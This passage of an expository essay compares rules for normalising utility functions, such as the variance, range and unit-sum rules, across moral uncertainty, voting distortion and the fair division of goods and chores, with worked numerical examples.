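All three meet the conditions for a safe scale factor, because adding a constant to every utility leaves the distances unchanged, multiplying every utility by a positive number multiplies the distances by the same number, and the distances are all zero only if the utilities are equal. Despite the rule's name, the variance itself would not work as a divisor, because doubling a utility function quadruples its variance, whereas a scale factor should only double.

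With equal weight on the four outcomes, Ben's divisor is 5 on all three measures. Ana's is smaller, because three of her four utilities lie close together:

| Divisor | Ana | Ben | Sum for A | Sum for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 4.21 | 5 | 2.38 | 2.24 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 2.75 | 5 | 3.64 | 2.36 |
| Mean absolute difference | 3.88 | 5 | 2.58 | 2.26 |

The group picks A in each case. Now delete D, which nobody would choose, since both people prefer B to it:

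| Divisor | Ana | Ben | Sum for A | Sum for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 4.50 | 4.71 | 2.22 | 2.34 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.30 |
| Mean absolute difference | 4.44 | 4.44 | 2.25 | 2.48 |

Removing D makes the group switch to B under all three rules. D was one of Ana's three poor outcomes, so her utilities are now more spread out. Ben now has two good outcomes and only one bad one, so his are less spread out. Under the range rule, the group picks B with or without D, because D is never anyone's only worst outcome.

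### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the rules by the "principle of equal say", which they first state loosely: theories in which someone has equal credence should have equal influence over that person's decisions. They use two theories about population to show how a choice of units can violate it. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, and average utilitarians want the highest average. If we set the units so that the two theories agree about a world with one inhabitant, then in our world of billions far more is at stake under the total theory, and it settles almost every choice. If we make them agree about a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, the average theory settles almost every choice. In either case, someone could be nearly certain of one theory and still have to act on the other.

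They test the rules on theories whose values are distributed differently. Two of these theories are mirror images, like the earlier pair of people, one of whom dreads a single outcome while the other longs for one. Sen's sum rule and the max-mean rule give such a pair unequal influence, while the range rule and the three new rules treat them alike. Theories that sort nearly everything into two classes, such as permissible and forbidden, count against the range rule, as do theories that place most options close together and a few very far out in both directions.

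Suppose there are 100 equally weighted outcomes. After normalisation, the gap between best and worst is:

| Shape of the utilities | Range | Standard deviation | Mean absolute difference | Deviation from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at the top, 50 at the bottom | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One best, one worst, 98 halfway | 1 | 14.1 | 50.5 | 100 |
| One worst, 99 level at the top | 1 | 10.1 | 50.5 | 100 |

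Under the range rule, a person of the first kind has a gap of 1 in half of all possible choices between two outcomes. For a person of the second kind, the gap is usually zero and very rarely larger than 0.5. The new rules make up for this by stretching the second person's scale.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues support the point with the example of Sophie, who must decide whether to lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. She has 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lying, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. The range rule makes lying as wrong under the first theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is under the second. Under this rule, Sophie must not lie, even if her credence in the first theory is only 0.000001%.

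Whether the variance rule permits her to lie depends on how all the other options are distributed. Suppose the absolutist theory puts half of them in each class, so that its gap between lying and not lying becomes 2, and suppose the lie would save four lives. She should lie if 0.99 × 4 / s is greater than 0.01 × 2, where s is the standard deviation of the utilitarian values, counted in lives, so s must be less than 198. The rule therefore permits the lie if most of the options on her list affect at most a few dozen people, but not if many of them affect thousands.

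The cases don't show which of the three new rules is best. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues found the variance rule and the mean absolute difference very similar in the examples they drew, and had no clear intuition about the rest. When extremes are rare, as in the last two rows of the table, the gap under the median rule is about twice that under the mean absolute difference and seven to ten times that under the variance rule.

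### Distance from indifference

Their first formal version of equal say starts from someone who is indifferent between all outcomes, and so has no influence on which outcome has the highest total. A person's influence is the distance from their utility function to the nearest function that gives every outcome the same utility. The utilities of n outcomes are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, where the indifferent functions form a straight line. With two outcomes, the nearest point on that line to (4, 1) is (2.5, 2.5), and the distance is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.12.

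In general, the nearest indifferent function gives every outcome the person's mean utility, so the distance is

√(Σ [u(o) − mean u]²) = √n · (standard deviation of u).

The paper equates the distance with the standard deviation, omitting a factor of √n that is the same for everyone and so doesn't affect the result. Ana's distance is 8.41 and Ben's is 10. To give them equal influence we have to equalise these distances, which is what the variance rule does.

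This is the ordinary distance of geometry, but distance can be measured in other ways. If we add up the absolute differences between coordinates, the nearest indifferent function lies at the median, and the distance is n times the mean absolute deviation from the median, which is 11 for Ana and 20 for Ben. If we take only the largest difference, the nearest indifferent function lies halfway between best and worst, and the distance is half the range, which is 5 for both. So the same argument supports the variance rule, the rule based on the median or the range rule, depending on how we measure distance. It supports neither Sen's sum rule nor the max-mean rule.

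Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that the ordinary distance is not obviously the right one. They find it especially well behaved because it treats all directions equally, but they leave the choice partly to mathematical taste. Swapping two outcomes leaves all three distances unchanged, as equal treatment of outcomes seems to require. The ordinary distance is also unchanged by rotations, which replace outcomes with combinations of outcomes, some with negative weights, but it is hard to see why a fair group should care about this property.

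### The chance of changing a decision

The second version borrows from voting theory, which measures a voter's power by the chance of casting the deciding vote when all the ways that others might vote are equally likely. Suppose we don't know what a group wants, and someone joins with a tiny weight p. The newcomer prefers A to B by a gap of g. They change the group's choice only if the group previously preferred B, and by less than about p · g. If the possible strengths of the group's preference are spread smoothly around zero with density f, the chance of this is about

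f · p · g.

The newcomer's chance of being decisive is thus proportional to the gap between their utilities for the two outcomes. Averaged over all pairs of outcomes, this chance is proportional to the mean absolute difference in their utilities, so dividing each person's utilities by their own mean absolute difference gives everyone the same average chance.

But people care more about winning some choices than others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to count the expected gain, which is the chance of changing the choice multiplied by the size of the gap:

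f · p · g².

The average squared difference in utility between two outcomes is twice the variance, so people expect to gain equally from a little extra weight exactly when their utilities have the same variance.

The full proof covers decisions between any finite number of options. Ties between three or more options become negligible as p shrinks, so only ties between pairs matter. The proof also assumes that the uncertainty about the group treats all options alike, and that an option's chance of being available doesn't depend on which others are. Under these assumptions, equal variance gives people equal influence on average over all the groups they might join, rather than within the actual group. Ana and Ben have equal variance after normalisation, but her gap between A and B is 2.14 and his is 2, so in a group of just the two of them, her preference prevails.

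Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure each person's gain on the scale that the normalisation rule itself produces, and call a rule self-consistent if gains are equal on that scale. This assumes that no truer scale exists. If people's utilities did come in a real common unit, we would have to divide each function by its variance, not its standard deviation, to equalise real gains. A person whose stakes were really twice as high would then count for half as much, which few would call fair.

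Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour variance because it is the only rule that both arguments can support, and it follows from what they consider the most natural form of each. The conclusion should remain tentative, because each argument yields variance only after a choice between several possible assumptions, and they concede that the choice in the first argument is open. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a LessWrong post about earlier joint work with the three philosophers, reports that they found no rule clearly superior to the others in every way. It says the range rule, which it calls the "dumbest", has the best formal properties.

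### One scale for each decision or one for all

Any of these rules can use either the options available in one decision or those in all the decisions someone might face. Sen called the two approaches narrow and broad. Lockhart's rule is narrow, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour the broad approach.

Their first argument is that every narrow rule of this statistical kind can produce cycles, as the range rule does when it is recomputed for each pair. Stated for ten people instead of credences, their example is:

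| Number of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are compared, normalisation preserves only which one each person prefers, so the group follows the majority. In this group of ten, B beats A by seven to three, C beats B by seven to three, and A beats C by six to four. If the group starts with A and pays a small fee for each swap, it can move to B, then to C, and back to A, which leaves all ten people worse off than when they started.

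Calculating each person's divisor from all three options removes the cycle. Everyone's utilities are then 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so everyone has the same divisor. The sums are 9 for A, 10 for B and 11 for C, so the group ranks C above B and B above A in every decision.

The second argument for the broad approach is that it allows some decisions to matter more than others. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers a person who could tell a lie to avoid minor awkwardness. Her credence is one third in Kantian ethics, which assigns 10 to telling the truth and −100 to lying, and two thirds in utilitarianism, which assigns them 1 and 2. If these numbers are on a common scale, telling the truth has an expected value of 4 and lying has one of −32. A narrow rule makes the gap between the options the same size under both theories, so lying wins because utilitarianism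 has more credence. A broad rule can let the choice matter much more under Kantian ethics than under utilitarianism.

The broad approach is harder to use because it requires knowing roughly where an option lies among all the options that could ever arise. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are looking for a standard of correct choice, not a procedure for making choices. That distinction is reasonable in philosophy, but it is less helpful to a committee that has to make a choice.

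### How much weight each outcome gets

A mean or a variance requires a weight for every outcome, and the choice of these weights (the measure over outcomes) can decide the result. If A, B and C have equal weights, then under the variance rule A wins when D has more than about 10% of the total weight, and B wins when D has less.

People can include far-fetched catastrophes on their list without letting them dominate the scale, if they can agree on a measure that gives such outcomes very little weight. Outcome E, for example, is worth 0 to Ana and −90 to Ben. Under the range rule, adding E multiplies Ben's divisor by ten. Under the variance rule with equal weights on all five outcomes, his standard deviation rises almost as much, from 5 to 38.3. It rises only to 10.7 if E has 1% of the weight, and to 5.09 if E has one part in ten thousand.

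Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose to weight each option by its probability under the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the credences that person starts from before any evidence. If the weights came from current credences instead, the exchange rate between theories would change as the person learned things. The person might then have to choose an option knowing that, once they had chosen it, they would wish they had chosen another.

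People differ in their priors, so a group has to settle on one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say this adds no new difficulty, since a group whose members disagree about probabilities can't in general have coherent preferences that also respect their unanimous preferences. But in Harsanyi's sum, the shared probabilities only determine how good a gamble is for each member. Under the variance rule, they also determine how much each member counts, so Ana has a reason to argue that D is likely even if D will never be chosen.

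*Intertheoretic utility comparison* also raises the worry that, under the variance rule, details nobody cares about can change a person's influence. Suppose two people must agree on a policy for two equally likely situations, and will learn which has arisen before they act. One cares only about the first situation and the other only about the second. Suppose also that the second situation has two equally likely versions, which differ only in the colour of the ink on a document. A policy can now prescribe a good action for one colour and a bad action for the other, and these partly cancel out. If all policies have equal weight, the variance of the second person's utility halves, and that person's influence rises by 41%. Their best and worst policies have the same utility as before, so the range rule gives the same result whether or not the colours are distinguished. The post describes this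 as a serious defect in the variance rule, because it prevents us from ignoring irrelevant facts.

### Infinite variance

On a finite list of outcomes with finite utilities, the variance is always finite. If utilities grow without limit on an infinite list, the range rule has no best outcome to set to 1, but the variance rule may still work. For example, if outcome number k has weight 1/2ᵏ and utility k, the mean and variance are both 2. MacAskill and colleagues count it as an advantage that the variance rule covers many unbounded theories.

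It doesn't cover all of them. Let the utility of outcome k be 1.5ᵏ, with the same weights. The mean is 3, but the variance is infinite. The standard deviation is about 57 if we include only the first 50 outcomes, and about 1,080 if we include the first 100. As we include more outcomes, dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the gap between any two particular outcomes towards zero. The person ends up with no influence, as if they were indifferent to everything, although they have strong preferences. The opposite happened to Ben, whose influence became enormous when his total was close to zero.

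The other two measures of spread are finite in this example. The deviation from the median is 1.5 and the mean absolute difference is 2.4. Both fail if utilities grow as fast as 2ᵏ, because the mean is then also infinite. Weights that fall fast enough prevent all these failures, but a prior that expresses someone's real beliefs may not have such weights.

### A fact, a fair weighting or a basis for agreement

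Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three ways to interpret a rule that sets Ana's standard deviation equal to Ben's, but don't commit to any of them.

Equal variance could be read as a factual claim that Ana's and Ben's preferences really are equally strong by this measure. Hausman read the range rule this way when he derived it from the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction. The three philosophers disagree about whether equal say is any evidence of how theories really compare. The difficulty is clear when comparing people, because Ben could still feel everything more intensely than Ana even if it is fair to give them equal influence.

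On the second reading, the rule sets fair weights however strong each person's preferences are. A group might know that one member has far stronger preferences than anyone else and still refuse to let that member decide everything. Karni and Weymark defended the range rule on similar grounds. Applied to theories, this approach prevents fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence but astronomical stakes determines what to do. Baker replies that normalisation avoids fanaticism only by making the method insensitive to stakes, and considers this too serious a drawback. A broad scale partly answers the objection by letting stakes vary from one decision to another, but it still can't represent one theory, or one person, as having more at stake in general.

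On the third reading, there is no fact about how Ana's and Ben's utilities compare, and the scale is a device for reaching an equitable agreement. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) tests the variance rule in this role. It studies agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate, but who may each take their own cooperation as evidence that similar agents elsewhere also cooperate. Caspar Oesterheld had suggested in 2017 that such agents could maximise a sum of utilities with equal variance. Treutlein describes the 2020 theorem as giving everyone an equal chance of changing the outcome, but the variance rule equalises expected gains, and it is the mean absolute difference that equalises the chance of changing the outcome.

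In his counterexample, two players have two actions each, and without a deal both take the action that is best for themselves:

| Who departs from their own best action | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Player 2 | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Both | −4 | 2 | −2 |

With equal weights, the two players' utilities have the same standard deviation, so the rule picks the outcome with the highest sum. Player 1 then gives up 1 so that player 2 can gain 3, and gets nothing in return. Treutlein concludes that player 1 would refuse, and that the agents should use a bargaining solution such as Nash's instead.

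The example also counts against the range rule, Sen's sum rule and every other rule that depends only on the spread of a person's utilities. Player 2's four utilities are player 1's plus 3, in a different order, so all these rules, like the variance rule, give the players equal scale factors and pick the same outcome. The case is also rather special, because no agreement could improve on what player 1 gets without a deal.

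The problem remains when everyone could gain. Suppose that, if Ana and Ben fail to agree, they get C with a probability of 10% and otherwise D, which is worth 0 to her and 1 to him. A coin toss between A and B would give Ana an expected 5.5 and Ben 5. With equal weights on the four outcomes, the variance rule picks A, which gives Ben 0, so he does better by refusing. If he is free to refuse, a normalised sum is a poor basis for agreement unless the group first excludes outcomes that leave someone worse off than no deal. If Ana and Ben belong to a community that has to adopt some policy, Ben's loss alone is not an objection, because almost any policy leaves somebody worse off than the alternative.

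## Dividing by the total in voting and fair division, from 2006

Philosophers and economists spent decades looking for a better divisor than the total. Computer scientists who study voting adopted the total, which seldom causes problems for them because they assume that no utility is negative and that each voter's utilities sum to 1. But when they study how to divide possessions and chores, the total can be zero or negative, because some items are worse than receiving nothing, and moving the zero point can't change that.

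### What a ranking leaves out

Ballots usually ask voters to rank the candidates, which doesn't show how much more a voter likes one than another. In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a measure of what this costs, called distortion. As Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) explain in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, it is the ratio

(highest total utility of any candidate) / (total utility of the winner),

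in the worst case over all elections and all utilities that fit the rankings. A voting rule with a distortion of 1 would always pick the best candidate.

Suppose 50 voters prefer X to Y, another 50 prefer Y to X, and the rule picks X. X's supporters may have only a slight preference, valuing both candidates at about 0.5, while Y's supporters value Y at 1 and X at 0. Y's total is then about 75, three times X's total of about 25.

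Without normalisation, the distortion could be far worse. Suppose X's supporters value X at 1 and Y at 0, while Y's supporters value Y at a million and X at 0. Picking X then gives a distortion of a million, and replacing the million with a larger number raises it without limit. Picking Y carries the same risk, because X's supporters could be the ones with the strong preferences. So a rule that picks a definite winner from rankings can't guarantee any limit on distortion in this election without normalisation. A lottery that gives each of m candidates an equal chance keeps the distortion to at most m whatever the units, because the expected total is at least 1/m of the best candidate's total.

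Distortion also requires non-negative utilities. If the best candidate's total is −1 and the winner's is −10, the ratio is 0.1, which wrongly looks better than the 1 that the best candidate would score. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) describes voters and candidates by lists of non-negative numbers, partly to avoid totals of mixed sign, and normalises both lists to keep the distortion finite.

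Both conditions together are called the unit-sum assumption. It resembles Sen's sum rule but doesn't require a voter's worst candidate to be worth 0, which matters a lot when there are few candidates. With only X and Y, Sen's rule and the range rule both amount to majority voting, and the two candidates would tie. The factor of 3 therefore comes entirely from letting the zero lie below both candidates, and in a vote for a single winner there is no obvious "nothing" outcome to use as that zero.

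The difference between unit-sum and Sen's sum rule shrinks as the number of candidates grows, because under Sen's rule a nearly indifferent voter can give almost every candidate the same small value and the last one 0. Any utilities that fit Sen's rule also fit the unit-sum assumption, so an upper limit on distortion under unit-sum also holds under Sen's rule.

### How bad the worst case is

Under plurality voting, the candidate with the most first-place votes wins. With n voters and m candidates, the winner has at least n/m first-place votes. Under unit-sum, a voter's favourite is worth at least 1/m to that voter, so the winner's total is at least n/m². No candidate's total exceeds n, so the distortion is at most m².

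Anshelevich and colleagues also sketch why no rule that picks a definite winner can do better than this order of magnitude. In an election with ten candidates and 800 voters, eight candidates have 100 first places each, and the other two, X and Y, each come second on 400 ballots. The rule might pick P, one of the eight, whose supporters all put X second. Those 100 supporters may be indifferent among all ten candidates, which gives each candidate 10 in total. The other voters who put X second may care only about their favourite, and those who put Y second may value their top two at 0.5 each. P then has a total of 10 and Y has 210. If the rule had picked X, X would also have had 10.

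Under the points method that Arrow criticised, known as the Borda rule, there is no limit to how many times greater another candidate's total utility can be than the winner's. If three voters rank four candidates a, c, b, d, then b, c, d, a, and then d, c, a, b, candidate c wins with 6 points against 4 for each rival. But if each voter values only their favourite, c's total utility is zero.

The range rule is known here as the unit-range assumption, and it gives plurality a much better guarantee. Each first place is now worth 1, so the winner's total is at least n/m and the distortion is at most m.

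Lotteries do better still, but they can also fall short. Suppose there are 100 candidates and 1,000 voters, and ten candidates have 100 first places each. Any lottery must give at least one of those ten a chance of at most 10%. If that candidate's supporters care about nobody else, and the other 900 voters are indifferent, the candidate has a total of 109 and every other candidate has 9. The lottery's expected total is then at most 19, so the best candidate's total is at least 5.7 times as large. Boutilier and colleagues had proved that, in general, the distortion of the best lottery grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of candidates. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule that achieves this rate under both unit-sum and unit-range. The rule uses committees in which as many voters as possible have a candidate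 they rank highly. This helps because a lottery that neglects a large group can fall far short if that group's members turn out to feel strongly and everyone else is indifferent.

The choice of normalisation also matters when voters must have no reason to misreport their rankings. The lowest achievable distortion is then of order √(m log m) under unit-sum and m^(2/3) under unit-range. Unit-sum therefore allows lower distortion for lotteries that meet this condition, although plurality has lower distortion under unit-range. If the aim is a large product of utilities, no normalisation is needed, and a lottery can come within a factor of order log m of the best product.

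These rates ignore constant factors, which matter in small elections. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) calculated exact values under unit-sum. They first showed that the worst case always occurs when each voter divides the 1 equally among some number of top candidates and gives the others 0. Any other unit-sum function is a weighted average of such functions. For example, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) is 30% of (1, 0, 0, 0), 40% of (½, ½, 0, 0) and 30% of (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0). Averaging functions can't make the shortfall worse than it is for the worst of them.

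The results cover rules that give points for each place on a ballot, and either elect the candidate with the most points or hold a lottery with chances proportional to the points:

| Candidates | Best rule found that elects the top scorer | Best lottery by points | Lottery with points 1, ½, ⅓, … | Lower limit for any lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.500 | 1.556 | 1.500 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.870 | 1.987 | 1.835 |
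| 4 | 8.333 | 2.188 | 2.354 | 2.092 |
| 5 | 11.418 | 2.474 | 2.682 | 2.303 |

With three to five candidates, the lottery with points 1, ½, ⅓ and so on has lower distortion than the lottery that is best as the number of candidates grows large. That second lottery has a distortion of 3.173 with five candidates.

Asking voters for slightly more than a ranking lowers the rate at which distortion grows. In *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026), voters report which of t thresholds each candidate reaches. For committees of a fixed size, the best lottery has a distortion of order m^(1/(t+1)), so with two thresholds the distortion is of order the cube root of m. But a question such as "is this candidate worth at least 0.2 to you?" makes sense only if voters have already put their utilities on the unit-sum scale.

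Other researchers replace the normalisation with an assumption about where preferences come from. One approach treats voters and candidates as points in a space and measures how badly the winner suits a voter by the distance between them, which puts all voters on the same scale. Under this assumption, Anshelevich and colleagues report a rule that picks a definite winner with a distortion of 3. Normalisation is needed again when the result is a whole ranking of candidates and voters differ in how much each position matters to them. *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (2026) divides these hidden weights by their total or by the largest of them, and finds that with m candidates the distortion is at least m/2 in the first case and m/4 in the second. Another approach assumes that voters rank candidates with some randomness and make fewer mistakes when they feel more strongly. The rankings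 of many voters then contain information about strength of feeling, and in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) the distortion of the Borda rule no longer grows with the number of candidates.

All the figures for unit-sum utilities measure how well a voting rule maximises a unit-sum total, but they give no reason to think that this total is the right thing to maximise.

### Aziz's seven justifications

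Aziz (2019) noticed in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that researchers mostly defend the assumption of normalised utilities by citing earlier papers that made it, and he collected the reasons he could find for it.

The first argument for dividing by the total is that it removes the arbitrary unit. Every safe scale factor also does this, and unlike the total, it doesn't depend on where the zero is set. The second argument is that what matters is the fraction of a person's greatest possible happiness that they get. This is a good reason to divide by the total when people share out goods, because a person who received everything would get the total. In an election only one candidate wins, so the most a voter can get is the value of their favourite, and this is a reason to divide by that value instead.

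Aziz argues that dividing by the total is fair because a voter who spreads one unit over the candidates has, in effect, one vote. Sen's objection to the range rule applies here too, since other formulas are just as symmetrical. A fourth reason for dividing by the total treats a utility as the probability that the person will like the item. These probabilities sum to 1 if the person will like exactly one item, but they sum to 10 for someone who is sure to like all ten.

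The next two reasons are practical. Without normalisation, a person who reports enormous values for every item gets every item. Dividing by the total prevents this, though not subtler manipulation. Normalising also makes it possible to prove limits on distortion, a use Aziz calls a "trick of the trade".

His own addition, the seventh, starts from that trick and reaches a guarantee that requires no comparison between people. Call an outcome α-Pareto-optimal, for some α between 0 and 1, if no other outcome would still give everybody at least as much utility, and somebody more, after its utilities were multiplied by α. Any outcome that achieves at least a fraction α of the highest normalised total is α-Pareto-optimal. Otherwise, some other outcome's total, multiplied by α, would exceed this outcome's total, so that other total would have to be above the highest. Changing anyone's unit multiplies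 both sides of that person's comparison by the same number, so the guarantee holds for the original utilities too.

The proof is sound, but it works for any positive scale factors, so it gives no reason to divide by the total rather than the range. It also doesn't show how to weigh people against each other. Outcome A is fully Pareto-optimal, even though it gives Ana everything she wants and Ben nothing. The guarantee also depends on where zero is set. With Ana's and Ben's original utilities, D is worth (0, 0) and B is worth (1, 10), so D fails for every positive α. If we add 10 to all their utilities, D is worth (10, 10) and B is worth (11, 20). Leaving lotteries aside, D is now 0.9-Pareto-optimal, although it is as bad as before. Aziz notes that he wrote the definition for positive utilities and that others could adapt it.

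A Harvard class by Kopec and Wang, *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, makes the same assumption. Students assign numbers between 0 and 1 to four snacks so that the numbers sum to 1. In his example, Kopec gives 0.6 to a snack bar, 0.3 to a Snickers, 0.1 to cheese and, because he is a vegetarian, 0 to jerky. According to the instructions, if a half chance of one snack is as good as another snack worth 0.3, the first must be worth 0.6. That is correct only if getting nothing, the other half of the gamble, is worth 0. The group then votes, and everyone has to take the winning snack. A vegetarian who would rather have nothing than jerky needs to give it a negative number, which the instructions don't allow.

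### When receiving nothing is the zero

In fair division, people divide a set of items among themselves. In the usual model, each person assigns a value to each item, and their utility is the sum of the values of the items they receive. Receiving nothing is worth 0, and receiving everything is worth the total of the person's values. Some items may be burdens, such as a debt or a night shift, and have negative values.

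If someone values a piano at 3 and a dog at −4, their total is −1. Dividing by it makes the piano worth −3 and the dog 4, so the procedure would give them the dog. If they value the dog at −3 instead, the total is zero and the division is impossible, even though their preferences are clear. In both cases, zero utility means receiving neither item, so the zero point isn't arbitrary.

The obvious cure is to add a constant to the item values until all of them are positive. This changes what the person wants. With values of 3 and −1 for two items, they would rather have the first alone than both. Add 1 to each value and they no longer mind the second item; add 2 and they want it:

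| Received | Original values (3, −1) | After adding 1 | After adding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First item | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second item | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 4 | 6 |

We can add a constant to the utility of every outcome, but here an outcome is a bundle of items. Adding 1 to the value of each item adds 1 to a bundle of one and 2 to a bundle of two, so it favours larger bundles. The change is harmless only if everyone must receive the same number of items, as when colleagues each work five of the month's night shifts.

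Another method is to divide positive values by their sum and negative values by the absolute value of theirs, so 3 and −1 become 1 and −1. This preserves how a person compares one good with another and one burden with another, but not how they compare goods with burdens. In this example, the person prefers having both items to having neither, but the scaled values add up to zero, which implies indifference. The method therefore suits a group that divides its goods and burdens separately.

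Dividing the values by the sum of their absolute values gives 0.75 and −0.25, which preserves all the person's preferences. This divisor failed for ordinary utility functions because it changed with the arbitrary choice of zero. It is safe for items because it equals the distance between the person's best and worst bundles. The best bundle contains every item they like and the worst contains every item they dislike, so the distance here is 3 − (−1) = 4. This fix is therefore the range rule applied to whole allocations instead of single items.

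This rule shares the range rule's weakness. A chore that someone would hate reduces the weight of their other preferences, even if nobody would ever give them that chore. The result also depends on how items are grouped. If the two items come as an inseparable pair worth 2, the divisor drops from 4 to 2 and the person's influence doubles. The variance rule over allocations is less sensitive to grouping here. With two people and equal weight on every allocation, the standard deviation is half the square root of the sum of squared item values, which is 1.58 for the separate items and 1 for the pair.

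### Normalised averages for goods and for chores

Eckart, Psomas and Verma (2024), in *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores*, keep goods and chores in separate problems and divide by the total in each. They then ask which way of combining the normalised values s₁ to sₙ treats people fairly. The candidates are the averages

[(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

Moore and colleagues described this family of rules, which ranges from the sum (p = 1) through the product (as p approaches 0) to the lowest value (as p approaches −∞).

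Their example of the need for normalisation has ten goods, each worth 1 to one person and a billion to another. Maximising the sum of utilities gives the second person all ten, and maximising the lowest utility gives the first person nine. Only maximising the product gives them five each. If each person's utilities are divided by their total for all ten goods, each good is worth 0.1 to both people, and maximising the lowest utility also gives them five each. The sum is then 1 for every allocation, so maximising it no longer favours any of them.

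Even after each person's utilities are divided by their total, maximising the sum can produce a very unequal division. Suppose Ana values ten goods at 0.1 each, while Ben values nine of them at 0.11 and the tenth at 0.01, so both totals are 1. The highest sum gives Ben the nine goods he values slightly more than Ana does, worth 0.99 to him, and leaves Ana with one good, worth 0.1 to her.

Eckart and colleagues prove that this is typical. For goods that people can split, every p of 0 or less guarantees each of n people at least 1/n of their own total, and no p above 0 does. Only p = 0 also guarantees that nobody prefers another person's share. With two people and indivisible goods, every p of 0 or less gives an efficient allocation in which removing one item ends any envy. With three or more people, negative values of p no longer guarantee even a weaker version of this, but rounding a divisible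 allocation does.

For chores, the group minimises the average of normalised costs instead. If Ana's and Ben's numbers are costs, minimising the sum leaves Ana with nine chores and a cost of 0.9, and Ben with a cost of 0.01. Minimising the average with p = 2 penalises large burdens more and gives them five chores each, at costs of 0.5 and 0.45. For p of 1 or more and divisible chores, nobody bears more than n^(1/p) times their fair share. With four people, this limit is four times for p = 1, which is no protection, twice for p = 2 and 1.15 times for p = 10, but no value of p guarantees that everyone bears at most their fair share.

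Eckart and colleagues show that without normalising, no rule based only on people's costs from each allocation can guarantee anything better than the trivial limit of n times the fair share. But fairness depends on both dividing by the total and choosing a suitable p. The sum used in most voting research, p = 1, is outside the range that works for goods and is useless for chores.

### Which notions of fairness depend on the scale

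Whether normalising matters depends on what a group means by fair. A person is envious if they would rather have someone else's bundle, which compares two numbers on their own scale. Aleksandrov (2020), *Jealousy-freeness and other common properties in Fair Division of Mixed Manna*, calls a person jealous if they get less utility from their bundle than someone else gets from theirs, which compares numbers on two people's scales.

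In Aleksandrov's example, one person values each of four goods at 1, and the other values only the first good, also at 1. An efficient allocation gives the first good to the second person and the rest to the first person. The first person then has 3 and the second has 1. The second person is jealous, and would still be jealous if the first person lost one good and had 2. After dividing by the totals, the first person has 0.75 and the second has 1, so the first person is jealous instead. Taking away the second person's only good removes this jealousy, so the same allocation now passes the test. Dividing by the totals doesn't change envy or Pareto-efficiency, because multiplying all of one person's values by a positive number doesn't change how that person ranks bundles of goods.

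A person who values nothing also causes a problem. Leaving them out doesn't affect anyone's envy. But if one person values four goods at 1 each and another values them all at 0, limiting jealousy to a single item requires giving the second person at least three of the goods.

For mixed items, Aleksandrov calls utilities normalised if everyone's total equals the same number c, which may be negative. This avoids the sign flip, because a person with a total of −1 reaches c = −2 by doubling their values. But a person with a total of 2 and another with a total of −1 can't both reach the same c without reversing one person's preferences. The requirement excludes many groups in which some people would want all the items together and others would not. Totals near zero still distort the comparison, because values of 100 and −99 have the same total as values of 1 and 0.

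### Good news for everyone or bad news for everyone

*Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) classifies such problems by what the group can achieve together, ignoring individual totals. A problem is positive if some allocation gives utility above 0 to everyone who could gain and exactly 0 to everyone else. It is null if the best the group can do without harming anyone is to leave everyone at 0, and negative if every allocation leaves someone below 0.

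In one of their examples, two people share two burdens and a third item that both value at λ. Think of the burdens as cleaning and cooking and the third item as a fee, all of which they can split. Cleaning is worth −1 to Ana and −2 to Ben, and cooking is worth −3 to Ana and −1 to Ben. If Ana cleans, Ben cooks and they split the fee equally, this is how they fare:

| λ | Ana's total | Ben's total | Utility of each | Type of problem |
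|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | positive |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | positive |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | null |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −0.5 | negative |

At λ = 3, dividing by the total reverses Ana's preferences and can't normalise Ben's, yet both can be better off with each taking the task they mind less. Dividing by the sum of absolute values avoids those failures, but maximising the sum of the normalised utilities doesn't leave both better off. The divisors are 7 for Ana and 6 for Ben, so the fee is worth 3/7 on her scale and 1/2 on his. The sum is therefore highest when Ben gets the whole fee and Ana does the cleaning for nothing.

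Bogomolnaia and colleagues recommend the competitive division. Everyone gets the same budget of artificial money, and prices are set so that every item is taken when people choose the bundles they like best. In a positive problem, the result maximises the product of gains among the people who can gain, which gives Ana and Ben 0.5 each at λ = 3. In a negative problem, the budget is negative and so are the prices of items that everyone dislikes, so each person has to take on a certain amount of burden. In both cases, changing someone's unit doesn't affect the result, so the rule needs no normalisation. It also leaves everyone on the same side of zero, or at exactly 0.

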